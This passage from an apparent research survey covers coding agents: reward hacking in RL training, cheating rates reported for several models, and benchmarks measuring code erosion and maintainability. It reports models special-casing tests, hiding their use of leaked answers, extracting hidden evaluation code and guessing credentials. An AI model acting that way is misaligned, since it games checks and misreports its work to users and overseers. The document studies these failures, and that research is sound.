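The 30% is a rough figure because it depends on what the reviewing model counts as overfitting. The first three behaviours went with lower pass rates, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the reward discourages them, because a model may take shortcuts mainly when a task is hard. Suppose that on hard tasks honest attempts pass 10% of the time and shortcuts 40%, while on easy tasks every attempt is honest and 80% pass. Shortcuts could then have a below-average pass rate overall, but training would still favour them because GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

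### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, discusses reward hacking separately. Anthropic defines it as maximizing a reward in a way that satisfies the rules of a task but not its purpose (definitions reproduced in a forum post by Taucher, 2025). Hard-coding means writing a solution that directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing means writing one that isn't general enough. The `shipping_cost` lookup table above is an example of both. According to the card, the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to behave this way. Anthropic later corrected the card's figures for impossible tasks in Claude Code, which are wrong in the first edition.

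*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this 2026 model took shortcuts on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts each. If the test was that small, the models differed by three attempts without the instruction and seven with it.

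Later cards describe the trend mostly in words:

- In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was substantially better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. Some outside users who tried the model early still complained that it made up data or did less than they had asked.
- In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, put its rate of successful cheating in training at or near the lowest of any recent model. It used answers that had leaked into its coding environment, without telling the user, about as often as earlier models did but significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

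Opus 5 therefore looks better than its predecessors on one measure of honesty about its work and worse on another. The developer also ran these tests on its own products, and a low rate in training could be partly due to the training tasks now having fewer loopholes.

Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own models, reports the opposite trend for a different shortcut, copying solutions. It compared test scores in a standard set-up with scores in a stricter one, to separate coding ability from access to known fixes. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in the standard set-up and 82.0% in the stricter one. Newer models generally lost more than older ones, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. These losses mostly concern copied solutions, so they don't contradict a fall in special-casing.

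### One model, three time horizons

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat shortcuts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

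| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks, and METR has no data left for several of those once it discards the cheating attempts. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had tried.

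METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this requirement didn't change any of its conclusions.

### Do test-based rewards teach these habits?

Faulty training tasks can teach a model to make checks pass without doing the task. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found tasks whose tests contradict the description. If a training set contains such a task and the model can see the tests, a program that follows the description gets a reward of 0, while one special-cased to the tests gets 1. GRPO then reinforces the special-cased program, most strongly when it is the only one in its group to pass.

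Zhao and colleagues, who built SpecBench, cite an experiment by Thaman in which further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits in tool-using agents from 0.6% to 13.9%.

The Qwen Team trained one version of Qwen-Turbo on test results alone and found that a growing share of its successes relied on shortcuts. In tests on three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of its attempts passed with the help of a suspected shortcut. The figure was 0.6% for a version of the model that was also penalised for such behaviour. This is good evidence that the reward encouraged shortcuts, but the penalties were mainly for looking up existing fixes, so the comparison provides little evidence about the four habits.

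Anthropic had a similar problem with tasks in which Claude operates a computer. Some accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and it then did the same in tasks it hadn't trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training.

Models also learn to satisfy checks other than tests in the wrong way. When the Qwen Team rewarded a model's web pages according to a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code.

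Shortcuts are not inevitable. Claude Mythos 5.1 also went through reinforcement learning, and its rate of successful cheating was among the lowest of recent models. Developers can repair faulty tasks, hide the tests, and penalize the shortcuts they know about. Hiding the tests works well against special-casing and edited tests, but much less well against the currency fallback, which passes whether or not the model has seen the test.

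## Does the code get worse as an agent keeps extending it?

Hidden tests make special-casing difficult, but they check a program only as it stands when the task ends, not whether its design can handle further changes. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark led by Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests this by making a coding agent extend its own program several times.

### Why one task hides a poor design

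One of the benchmark's problems asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first step, the tool only has to search Python files, and it labels every match "python". An agent could build that assumption into the search:

```python
def search(root, rules):
    for path in root.rglob("*.py"):
        for match in find_matches(path, rules):
            report(path, "python", match)
```

Or it could keep the language in a table:

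```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}

def search(root, rules):
    for path in root.rglob("*"):
        language = LANGUAGES.get(path.suffix)
        if language:
            for match in find_matches(path, rules):
                report(path, language, match)
```

Both versions print the same matches, so they get the same result on any test of the first step. A reviewer might prefer the first version, since nobody has asked for a second language yet.

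The second step adds JavaScript and C++, which have nine file extensions between them. In the table version, the agent adds nine entries and doesn't change the loop. In the first version, it has to rewrite the loop and find every other place where the code works only for Python.

The third step is harder for both. It lets users search by structure, using patterns in which a placeholder such as `$X` stands for any single piece of code. Plain text search can't do this, so each language needs its own parser. An agent can add a branch for each language wherever the program needs one, but later steps introduce automatic corrections and more languages, and each new language requires more branches. In one agent's final version, a single 117-line function handled nearly all the matching.

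### How SlopCodeBench measures decline

The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. Most problems ask for command-line programs or small web services, such as a backup scheduler or a password manager. According to *SlopCode Bench*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, the task describes only the program's inputs and required outputs, so the agent chooses the structure. The agent sees a few examples but no tests. It starts each checkpoint in a new session, with its own earlier code but no memory of writing it.

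Hidden tests check the behaviour, and two further measures describe the code. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a "mass",

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For example:

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | Lines | Mass |
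|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| `load_rules` | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| `report` | 6 | 25 | 30 |

Only `main` is above the threshold, so erosion is 200 / 250 = 0.8.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match any of a list of wasteful patterns, such as a chain of `if` statements that could be a lookup table. If 25 lines in a 100-line program match a pattern and 15 are duplicates, with 5 lines in both groups, verbosity is 0.35.

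### What happened over the checkpoints

The benchmark's designers first ran 15 agents with a minimal prompt. None solved any problem from start to finish. Kadam notes that the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the agent has also solved all the earlier ones.

The 14.8% is 29 checkpoints, fewer than one per problem, so most runs had already failed by the first or second checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only each checkpoint's own tests counted, and it passed the core tests for 66.8%. The low strict score therefore mostly reflects details that the agent missed early on, so it is weak evidence that the code got worse.

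The structural measures are better evidence. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. A growing program has more functions of every kind, but the average complexity of the most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool for managing resources, and the tool's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the erosion formula, the function's mass grew about 18-fold. The first version used Python's standard library to read the user's options, but the last read them by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options (one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`). A single helper function could have replaced all fourteen branches.

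This kind of repetition accounts for nearly all of the rise in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

### How human projects compare

The designers calculated the same measures for 473 Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from each one's history:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
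| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical change in erosion per step | +0.026 | +0.005 |
| Typical change in verbosity per step | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

A step is a checkpoint for the agents and the interval between two sampled commits for the repositories. Erosion in human projects rose about as often as it would by chance. Verbosity rose in most of them too, with a fairly small difference from agents.

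By these measures, the agents' code got worse as they extended it, but most of the gap in the first two rows was already there in their first versions. If agents average 0.68 and their score rises by 0.026 per checkpoint, those first versions must have scored about 0.6. Similar arithmetic gives an initial verbosity of about 0.4, twice the human average.

It is less certain whether that makes the agents' code worse than comparable human code, because the two groups contain different kinds of software. The agents wrote new programs with many options and commands, which tend to have one large function that chooses between them. The human repositories include established libraries and frameworks, where such a function would be a small part of the code. If the example program above gained 50 simple functions with a mass of 25 each, its erosion would drop from 0.8 to 0.13 without any change to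 `main`.

Size probably doesn't explain everything, though. Popular projects are usually larger, but repositories with at least 10,000 GitHub stars average only 0.37, compared with 0.33 for those with fewer than 100.

The steps being compared also differ in size. Even late in a run, the lines an agent changes at one checkpoint amount to about 30% of the program, which would be a very large change in a mature project. Programmers working through the same checkpoints would be a fairer comparison.

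Some of the patterns that count towards verbosity are based on habits its designers had seen in agents' code, so agents would score worse than people even if people had equally wasteful habits of other kinds. This affects the comparison between agents' and people's scores more than the trend, which comes from duplication. But duplication can be deliberate, as in Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library that keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. That gives it a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average.

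### Differences between models

In the original experiments, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had an average erosion of about 0.5 with the minimal prompt. The other models scored between 0.64 and 0.76, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was among the worst. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has since added newer models. Some of its results from November 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison, are:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Checkpoints solved (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity |
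|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
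| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Verbosity has fallen in several newer models, but erosion has not steadily improved. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the second-highest solve rate of the 34 runs on the leaderboard and also the highest erosion. Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5's code was much less eroded at the higher effort setting, but the model solved slightly fewer checkpoints and cost about four times as much per checkpoint.

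SlopCodeBench has so few problems that small differences in solve rates mean little. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) put its 95% margin of error at 15.5 percentage points. The margin is narrower for scores far from 50%, but it would still cover most of the differences in the table. The leaderboard gives only averages over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

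### What better instructions changed

The minimal prompt asks the agent to implement a program that fully meets the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do," so an agent that never refactors is arguably following the prompt. The designers therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. An "anti-slop" prompt lists faults to avoid, such as oversized functions, unusual defensive checks and long `if`/`else` chains. A "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor, and includes a similar list.

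The anti-slop prompt had the larger effect on the code:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved (strict) | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The designers write in their summary that guidance reduces initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third. The verbosity column roughly matches this, but the reductions in erosion range from 34% to 57%. These reductions are averages over whole runs, so the effect at the first checkpoint could differ.

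When given a few added lines of instructions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with lower erosion than the average human repository. The twofold gap between agents and people therefore depends heavily on using a prompt that asks only for working code. Part of the improvement is expected, because the added instructions warn against much of what the two measures count.

The instructions mostly didn't slow the decline from one checkpoint to the next, although GPT-5.4's code improved over the run with the anti-slop prompt. The benefit of starting with better code still lasts a long time. If GPT-5.5's erosion rose at the average rate of 0.026 per checkpoint, it would take more than ten checkpoints to cancel its initial improvement of 0.28, and the longest problem has eight.

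The two prompts that improved the code also lowered the strict solve rate and raised costs by about 12%. Across the three models, the solve rate fell on average by 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and by 3.6 with plan-first. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.5, which solved 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, down from 29. A later section covers other attempts to improve code through prompts and feedback.

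### Does erosion make the next change harder?

Erosion matters to a project only if it makes the code harder to work with. The designers checked whether a program's erosion at one checkpoint predicted the agent's results at the next. Its correlation with the pass rate was practically zero (−0.018). Erosion was weakly correlated with higher cost (0.167), but the number of lines predicted both cost (0.502) and pass rate (−0.212) better. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length made little difference.

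An experiment that lowers erosion directly is a stronger test. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on 35 of the 36 problems. Whenever an agent changed its code, it received a list of the changed functions with complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions without the measurements.

| Model | Final erosion, control group | Final erosion, with complexity reports |
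|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |

Rising erosion is therefore not inevitable. An agent that gets regular measurements can keep it near zero through every checkpoint.

But the agents did this largely by splitting functions, which had also made the branch version of the shipping program look better than it was. In the example above, dividing `main` into three functions with complexities of 7, 7 and 8 would reduce erosion from 0.8 to 0 without removing any branches. To estimate the effect of splitting, Chapados and colleagues merged every helper function with only one caller back into that caller, in both groups. For the three models other than Claude Haiku 5.5, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained.

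Some of the improvement was real. Total branching fell by 14–21% for those three models, and their code became less verbose. Splitting code into functions can also help readers, because a well-named function may save them from reading its code, but the erosion score can't distinguish a useful split from an arbitrary one.

Near-zero erosion didn't lead to more working code. When the agents received reports on both complexity and untested lines, they scored 1.7 points lower than the control group on the hidden tests at the last checkpoint (95% interval from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 higher). Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in larger programs and over longer sequences of changes, which is plausible, but they didn't test this in their experiment.

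These results weaken the idea that longer training episodes would make a test-based reward favour maintainable code. If erosion hardly affects whether the next checkpoint's tests pass, a reward covering several checkpoints would do little to discourage it. The near-zero correlation doesn't prove this, because it combines different models and problems, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. A model that is unusually capable and unusually untidy, as GPT-6 Sol appears to be, could hide a real effect. SlopCodeBench, like other tests of released models, also doesn't show whether test-based rewards caused the erosion.

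Agents can fail over long sequences even if their code never becomes harder to extend. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. As in SlopCodeBench, each request built on the agent's own earlier code. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. If every request in a chain had an independent 5% chance of failure, an agent would complete all 20 without a mistake 36% of the time. The actual figure was 39%. In another 12% of chains, the agent made a mistake or broke an earlier test, but the final program passed every test.

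Cuadron and Gupta trace most of the damage to mistakes that the agent didn't notice. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but on 78.1% when three or more were. Part of that drop occurs because mistakes cluster around difficult requests, so Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the human developers' code as the starting point for the requests that followed a mistake. The failure rate was then 9 to 19 percentage points lower.

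A more direct test is to give an agent the same new task on human-written code and on agent-written code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the disadvantage of agent-written code disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Patel and colleagues, however, found agent-written code less maintainable overall.

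## Is the code harder to build on than human code?

Two experiments compared making the same change to code that AI had written or helped to write and to code written without AI. Agents made the change in one experiment, and human developers made it in the other.

### The same function by two authors

Patel and colleagues built a method called CodeThread that splits an existing benchmark task in two. It takes the codebase as it stood before the original fix and deletes the bodies of certain functions, leaving only their names and parameters. Then:

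1. An agent writes the missing bodies from a description of what they should do. The original bodies serve as the human-written version.
2. The same agent attempts the benchmark's original issue twice, once on top of its own code and once on top of the human code. Hidden tests decide each result.

For the shop's new 10-euro band, CodeThread would delete the body of `shipping_cost` and have an agent rewrite it to restore the old tariff. The agent would then add the band to both its own version and the shop's original.

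The agent's restored code counts only if it passes every test of the existing behaviour and still fails every test for the follow-on issue. The two versions therefore give the same results on these tests.

The experiment used four models on four benchmarks, including FeatBench, which asks for new features. The table shows how often each model solved the follow-on issue on human code and on its own code. It covers only the tasks usable for all four models. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last row totals the four benchmarks.

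| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99 tasks) | 71.7% → 66.7% | 62.6% → 61.6% | 65.7% → 62.6% | 74.7% → 68.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1% → 50.0% | 46.9% → 50.0% | 62.5% → 59.4% | 65.6% → 62.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | 46.3% → 38.6% | 39.0% → 39.8% | 45.2% → 32.0% | 43.6% → 36.7% |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0% → 56.2% | 56.2% → 43.8% | 62.5% → 56.2% | 56.2% → 56.2% |
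| All (406) | 53.2% → 47.0% | 46.1% → 46.1% | 52.2% → 42.6% | 53.4% → 47.3% |

The largest drop is 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model did better on its own code in three of the sixteen comparisons, by at most two tasks each time, and tied in one. Every difference in the Multilingual row is a single task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is two tasks.

Across all 406 tasks, the average drop is about 5.5 points. GPT-5 showed no drop, solving 187 tasks from either starting point. In METR's study, maintainers rated GPT-5's code quality well below that of the Anthropic models, so a style that people dislike may not hinder an agent.

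### Which differences predicted failure?

Across each model's full set of usable tasks, the two attempts had different outcomes in 454 of about 2,500 pairs. In 64.3% of those 454, the agent succeeded only on the human code, and in 35.7% only on its own code.

Some of these disagreements must be accidental, because agents vary from run to run and each attempt ran only once. Accidents should favour each side about equally. If all of the roughly 162 wins for agent code were accidents, a similar number of the 292 wins for human code would be too. That would leave about 130 wins, or 5% of all pairs, that depend on who wrote the code.

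Patel and colleagues then used logistic regression to look for features that predict which side wins a disagreement. This method estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds that the human code wins. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity in the agent's restored code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity in the agent's restored code | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
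| Higher Halstead volume in the agent's restored code | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| More lines in the agent's restored code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent changed how the code validates input or handles errors | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| More lines after the follow-on change to the agent's code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Easier task (other models solved it more often) | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

To see what 1.83 means, suppose the human code wins 60% of disagreements when the agent has left validation and error handling unchanged. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.83 gives about 2.75, so the human code would win about 73% of disagreements when the agent has changed them.

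The first four rows don't prove that complexity is harmless, because their ranges are wide and the experiment gave agents little freedom to choose a bad structure. People had already chosen the functions and their parameters, and the descriptions listed implementation steps in order. An agent told to look up the home price and then double it for foreign parcels will probably write something like the table version of the shipping program.

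All the features together explain only a little of the outcome, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069 on a scale where 0 means no predictive value. A language model also labeled which code had changed its error handling. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 48, but had seen the model's reasoning first. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

### An error that doesn't reach the caller

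One case concerns a C function, `clusterManagerMoveSlot`, which moves part of a database from one server to another. In outline, with invented names for the helper functions, the two versions handle a failed move like this:

```c
// human version: tell the caller that the move failed
if (!move_keys(source, target, slot, &err))
    return 0;

// agent's version: after certain errors, print a message and carry on
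if (!move_keys(source, target, slot, &err)) {
    if (has_known_keyword(err))
        printf("%s\n", err);
    else
        return 0;
}
```

The agent's version and the human version both pass the existing tests. But after certain errors, the agent's version no longer gives its caller the 0 that signals a failure, so the caller can't react to the failed move. When the agent made the follow-on change to this version, it kept the behaviour, which made a test fail. The same agent passed when it made the change to the human code.

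A strict reviewer would say the agent's function was wrong from the start and the old tests missed it. So at least part of the gap comes from hidden errors rather than from code that is hard to read or extend. This may also explain why the comparison at the end of the previous section found no disadvantage once inherited code had passed all earlier tests. Passing those tests rules out more hidden errors when the tests are thorough.

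A language model examined 262 cases in which the human code won and the agent's restored code differed from it in more than style. The difference remained intact after the follow-on change in 86% of them, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 54 cases, or 20.6%. If more than half of the human code's wins happened by chance, as the earlier estimate allows, those 54 cases would be perhaps two-fifths of the wins that need explaining, and the rest are still unexplained.

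CodeThread's task selection may also bias the results against the agents. In a bug-fixing task, the human code contains the bug. If an agent restores the function without the bug, it passes the follow-on tests too early and CodeThread drops the task, which excludes some of the agents' best work. Patel and colleagues write that a large majority of tasks remain after this filter, but their results for SWE-bench Verified cover only 186 to 233 of 441 eligible tasks, depending on the model.

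### When people make the next change

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to the search function of a small Java web application for recipes. About half of them used AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second phase, 75 other people each received one of these solutions at random and, without using AI, extended the search to take account of cost.

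| Second phase | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth afterwards (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage afterwards | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, the company where the lead researcher works. It starts at 10 and falls with the number and severity of code smells. None of the four differences is statistically significant. The 37-minute advantage for AI-assisted code has a 95% range from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower.

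In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter for people with AI assistants, and the second phase found no sign that their code was harder for the next developer to build on. A second analysis found that CodeHealth was slightly higher, by 0.10 points, in code started by a habitual AI user. However, the first-phase groups were not random, because people worked in the way they preferred.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75. That gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Times were also imprecise, because about half the participants took breaks and most of them had to estimate their working time.

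The completion times also don't show whether awkward code made some people give up. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and the analysis leaves out everyone else.

The code also differed in structure, which the averages don't show. AI-assisted solutions tended to put several cases into one method, and the next developer often added another. As a result, 55% of the people who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of those who inherited code written without AI. People who worked without AI more often split the search into smaller methods. This led to a different code smell, because their successors more often passed long lists of separate numbers and strings between methods.

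### Why the two studies may differ

In *Echoes of AI*, a developer supervised the assistant and could delete an unwanted fallback before anyone else had to work on the code. The participants used tools from late 2024, and none of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. In CodeThread, agents worked alone, and nobody reviewed their code before the next change.

The two studies also measure difficulty differently. Developers in the recipe experiment could run the acceptance tests as they worked, so a fault in the inherited code would slow them down, whereas CodeThread's agents couldn't see the tests and could fail the whole task because of the same kind of fault. An experiment with 75 people extending one small application would also probably not have detected an effect as small as CodeThread's average of 5.5 points.

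Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to extend the agent-written code from CodeThread. Patel and colleagues considered this but decided it would take too many developers.

Evidence from real projects is also mixed. Mao and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that AI-written code received more edits over the following months. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of pull requests by five coding agents in popular repositories, found that the agents' pull requests needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones, and sometimes less. Compared with human pull requests, the odds that developers later reversed a change were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. People may give agents simpler and better-specified tasks, which would make the agents' code look easier to maintain.

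### Does it matter if machines do the maintenance?

So far we have assumed that code which is hard to change is worth avoiding, but one could argue that this will soon stop being true. Maintainability became important because people read slowly, forget what they read and are expensive to employ. An agent can read the whole shipping program in seconds and edit twelve prices as easily as one. If tests then confirm the prices, the shop has no reason to care whether the tariff is in a table. It could even have a model write a new program whenever the requirements change.

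This argument works only if agents are about as reliable in badly structured code as in good code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models refactor 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, each 60 to 120 lines long. Half had a CodeHealth score of at least 9, and half scored below 9. The researchers used the contest tests to check whether refactoring had broken the programs. Models broke the healthier programs 15–30% less often, so if a model broke 20% of the less healthy programs, it would break 14–17% of the healthier ones.

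CodeHealth also predicted failures better than line count did. But the programs with low CodeHealth probably needed more refactoring, which gives a model more chances to break something. Difficult contest problems may also lead to both convoluted solutions and refactorings that break easily. The study shows that agents fail more often on programs with low CodeHealth, but not that cleaning up the same program would make them fail less.

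In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) had a medium-sized open model write tests for about 24,600 contest programs. They then planted small bugs in the programs and measured the share that the tests caught. For Java, the median share caught rose from 35% in the programs with the lowest CodeHealth to 95% in those with the highest. The correlation across individual programs was only 0.21, so CodeHealth is a poor predictor of how well the model will do on any one program. For Python, the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for program length.

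CodeScene, whose employees helped write both papers, sells tools based on CodeHealth and so benefits from evidence that agents need healthy code. However, its researchers also led *Echoes of AI* and published a result that gives customers no cause for alarm, which makes them more credible.

Studies from outside the company found weaker links between code structure and agents' errors. Complexity measures hardly predicted agents' failures in CodeThread or SlopCodeBench. CodeHealth covers more than 25 code smells, so it might detect problems that these narrower measures miss. On present evidence, though, hidden changes in behaviour are a clearer danger to agents than complicated functions.

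### What messy code costs in tokens

Agents might also need more tokens to work with messy code, and providers charge by the token. In Wirdemann and colleagues' study, the median number of input tokens was 45% higher for the least healthy Java programs than for the healthiest, and 44% higher for C++. Part of the difference in C++ is because the unhealthy programs are longer. In Python, the link between code health and token use disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of lines.

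An agent working on a project may read the same file several times. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on matched pairs of cleaner and messier code. The agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner code, and the paper's explanation is that the code's structure affects rereading. The study doesn't show whether the savings add up over a year of changes.

In ordinary projects, pull request size could also explain why unhealthy code takes more tokens to review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests by agents, notes that unhealthy code may come in larger pull requests. If size explains the whole difference, a team would save more tokens by keeping pull requests small than by cleaning up the code.

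Any extra token cost would be small. Running GPT-5.5 cost about $1.51 per checkpoint in SlopCodeBench's original experiments. If messy code had raised that by 45%, the increase would have been 68 cents, or about a minute of a well-paid programmer's time. Token costs could matter to a company that runs agents millions of times, but one more failure that reaches customers can easily cost more than the tokens for hundreds of changes.

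### Can better models repair the code later?

Even if messy code causes errors today, a team could reasonably leave some kinds of mess for a better model to clean up. For example, the branch version of the shipping program contains everything a model needs to turn it into the table version. The repair shouldn't change any price, so the model can check it by running both versions on thousands of parcels and comparing the results. Agents working on SlopCodeBench already simplified some code when they received regular complexity reports.

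Delaying the repair can lead to more failures, because every change in the meantime builds on the old code. If agents fail 5.5 percentage points more often on that code, as they did on average in CodeThread, a project that makes 200 changes before the repair would have about 11 more failures. The team also can't count on agents to fix the code along the way, since agents in CodeThread usually left the earlier differences in behaviour unrepaired.

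Other problems are harder to repair because the code doesn't contain the information needed to fix them. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites an argument by Storey that AI shifts debt more than it removes it. Besides technical debt in the code, a team can build up "cognitive debt", when its members no longer share an understanding of the program, and "intent debt", when nobody has recorded the reasons for its design. Borg and colleagues likewise warn that developers who rely on assistants may have only a shallow understanding of their own codebase.

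The shop's half-finished tariff edit shows why this matters for repair. A future model could easily detect that a 7 kg parcel costs 10 euros at home and 24 abroad, when every other foreign price is double the home price. But the code doesn't show whether a programmer forgot the second edit or the shop charges more on purpose. Without that information from someone at the shop, the model could leave a mistake in place or undo a deliberate decision.

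## Can code quality be added to the training reward?

A later repair can't recover the reasons behind a price if nobody recorded them, so it would help if models wrote clearer code to begin with. One way to encourage this is to change the training reward, so that a program earns credit for its quality as well as for passing its tests. Trainers could take the quality score from any of five sources:

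| Source of the score | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysers | Little computing time | Anything outside their rules, such as a tariff duplicated in different code |
| Running time | Careful timing, and a reference program to compare with | How easy the code is to read or change |
| Reviewer models trained on preferences | A large collection of paired examples | Whatever the pairs don't show, such as the rest of the project |
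| Written rubrics | Expert time for every task, and a model to grade the answers | Faults that the rubric's author didn't foresee |
| Success on later changes | At least one more attempt for every program | Changes that nobody tried |

Analysers take little compute but are slow to start, which matters when training produces thousands of programs at a time. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write secure code, reduced this delay by sending many programs to the analyser in one batch, so that it checked thousands in under a minute.

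Rubrics take a lot of human work to write. Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, including its rubric. At that rate, a training set of 2,000 tasks would take over 80,000 hours.

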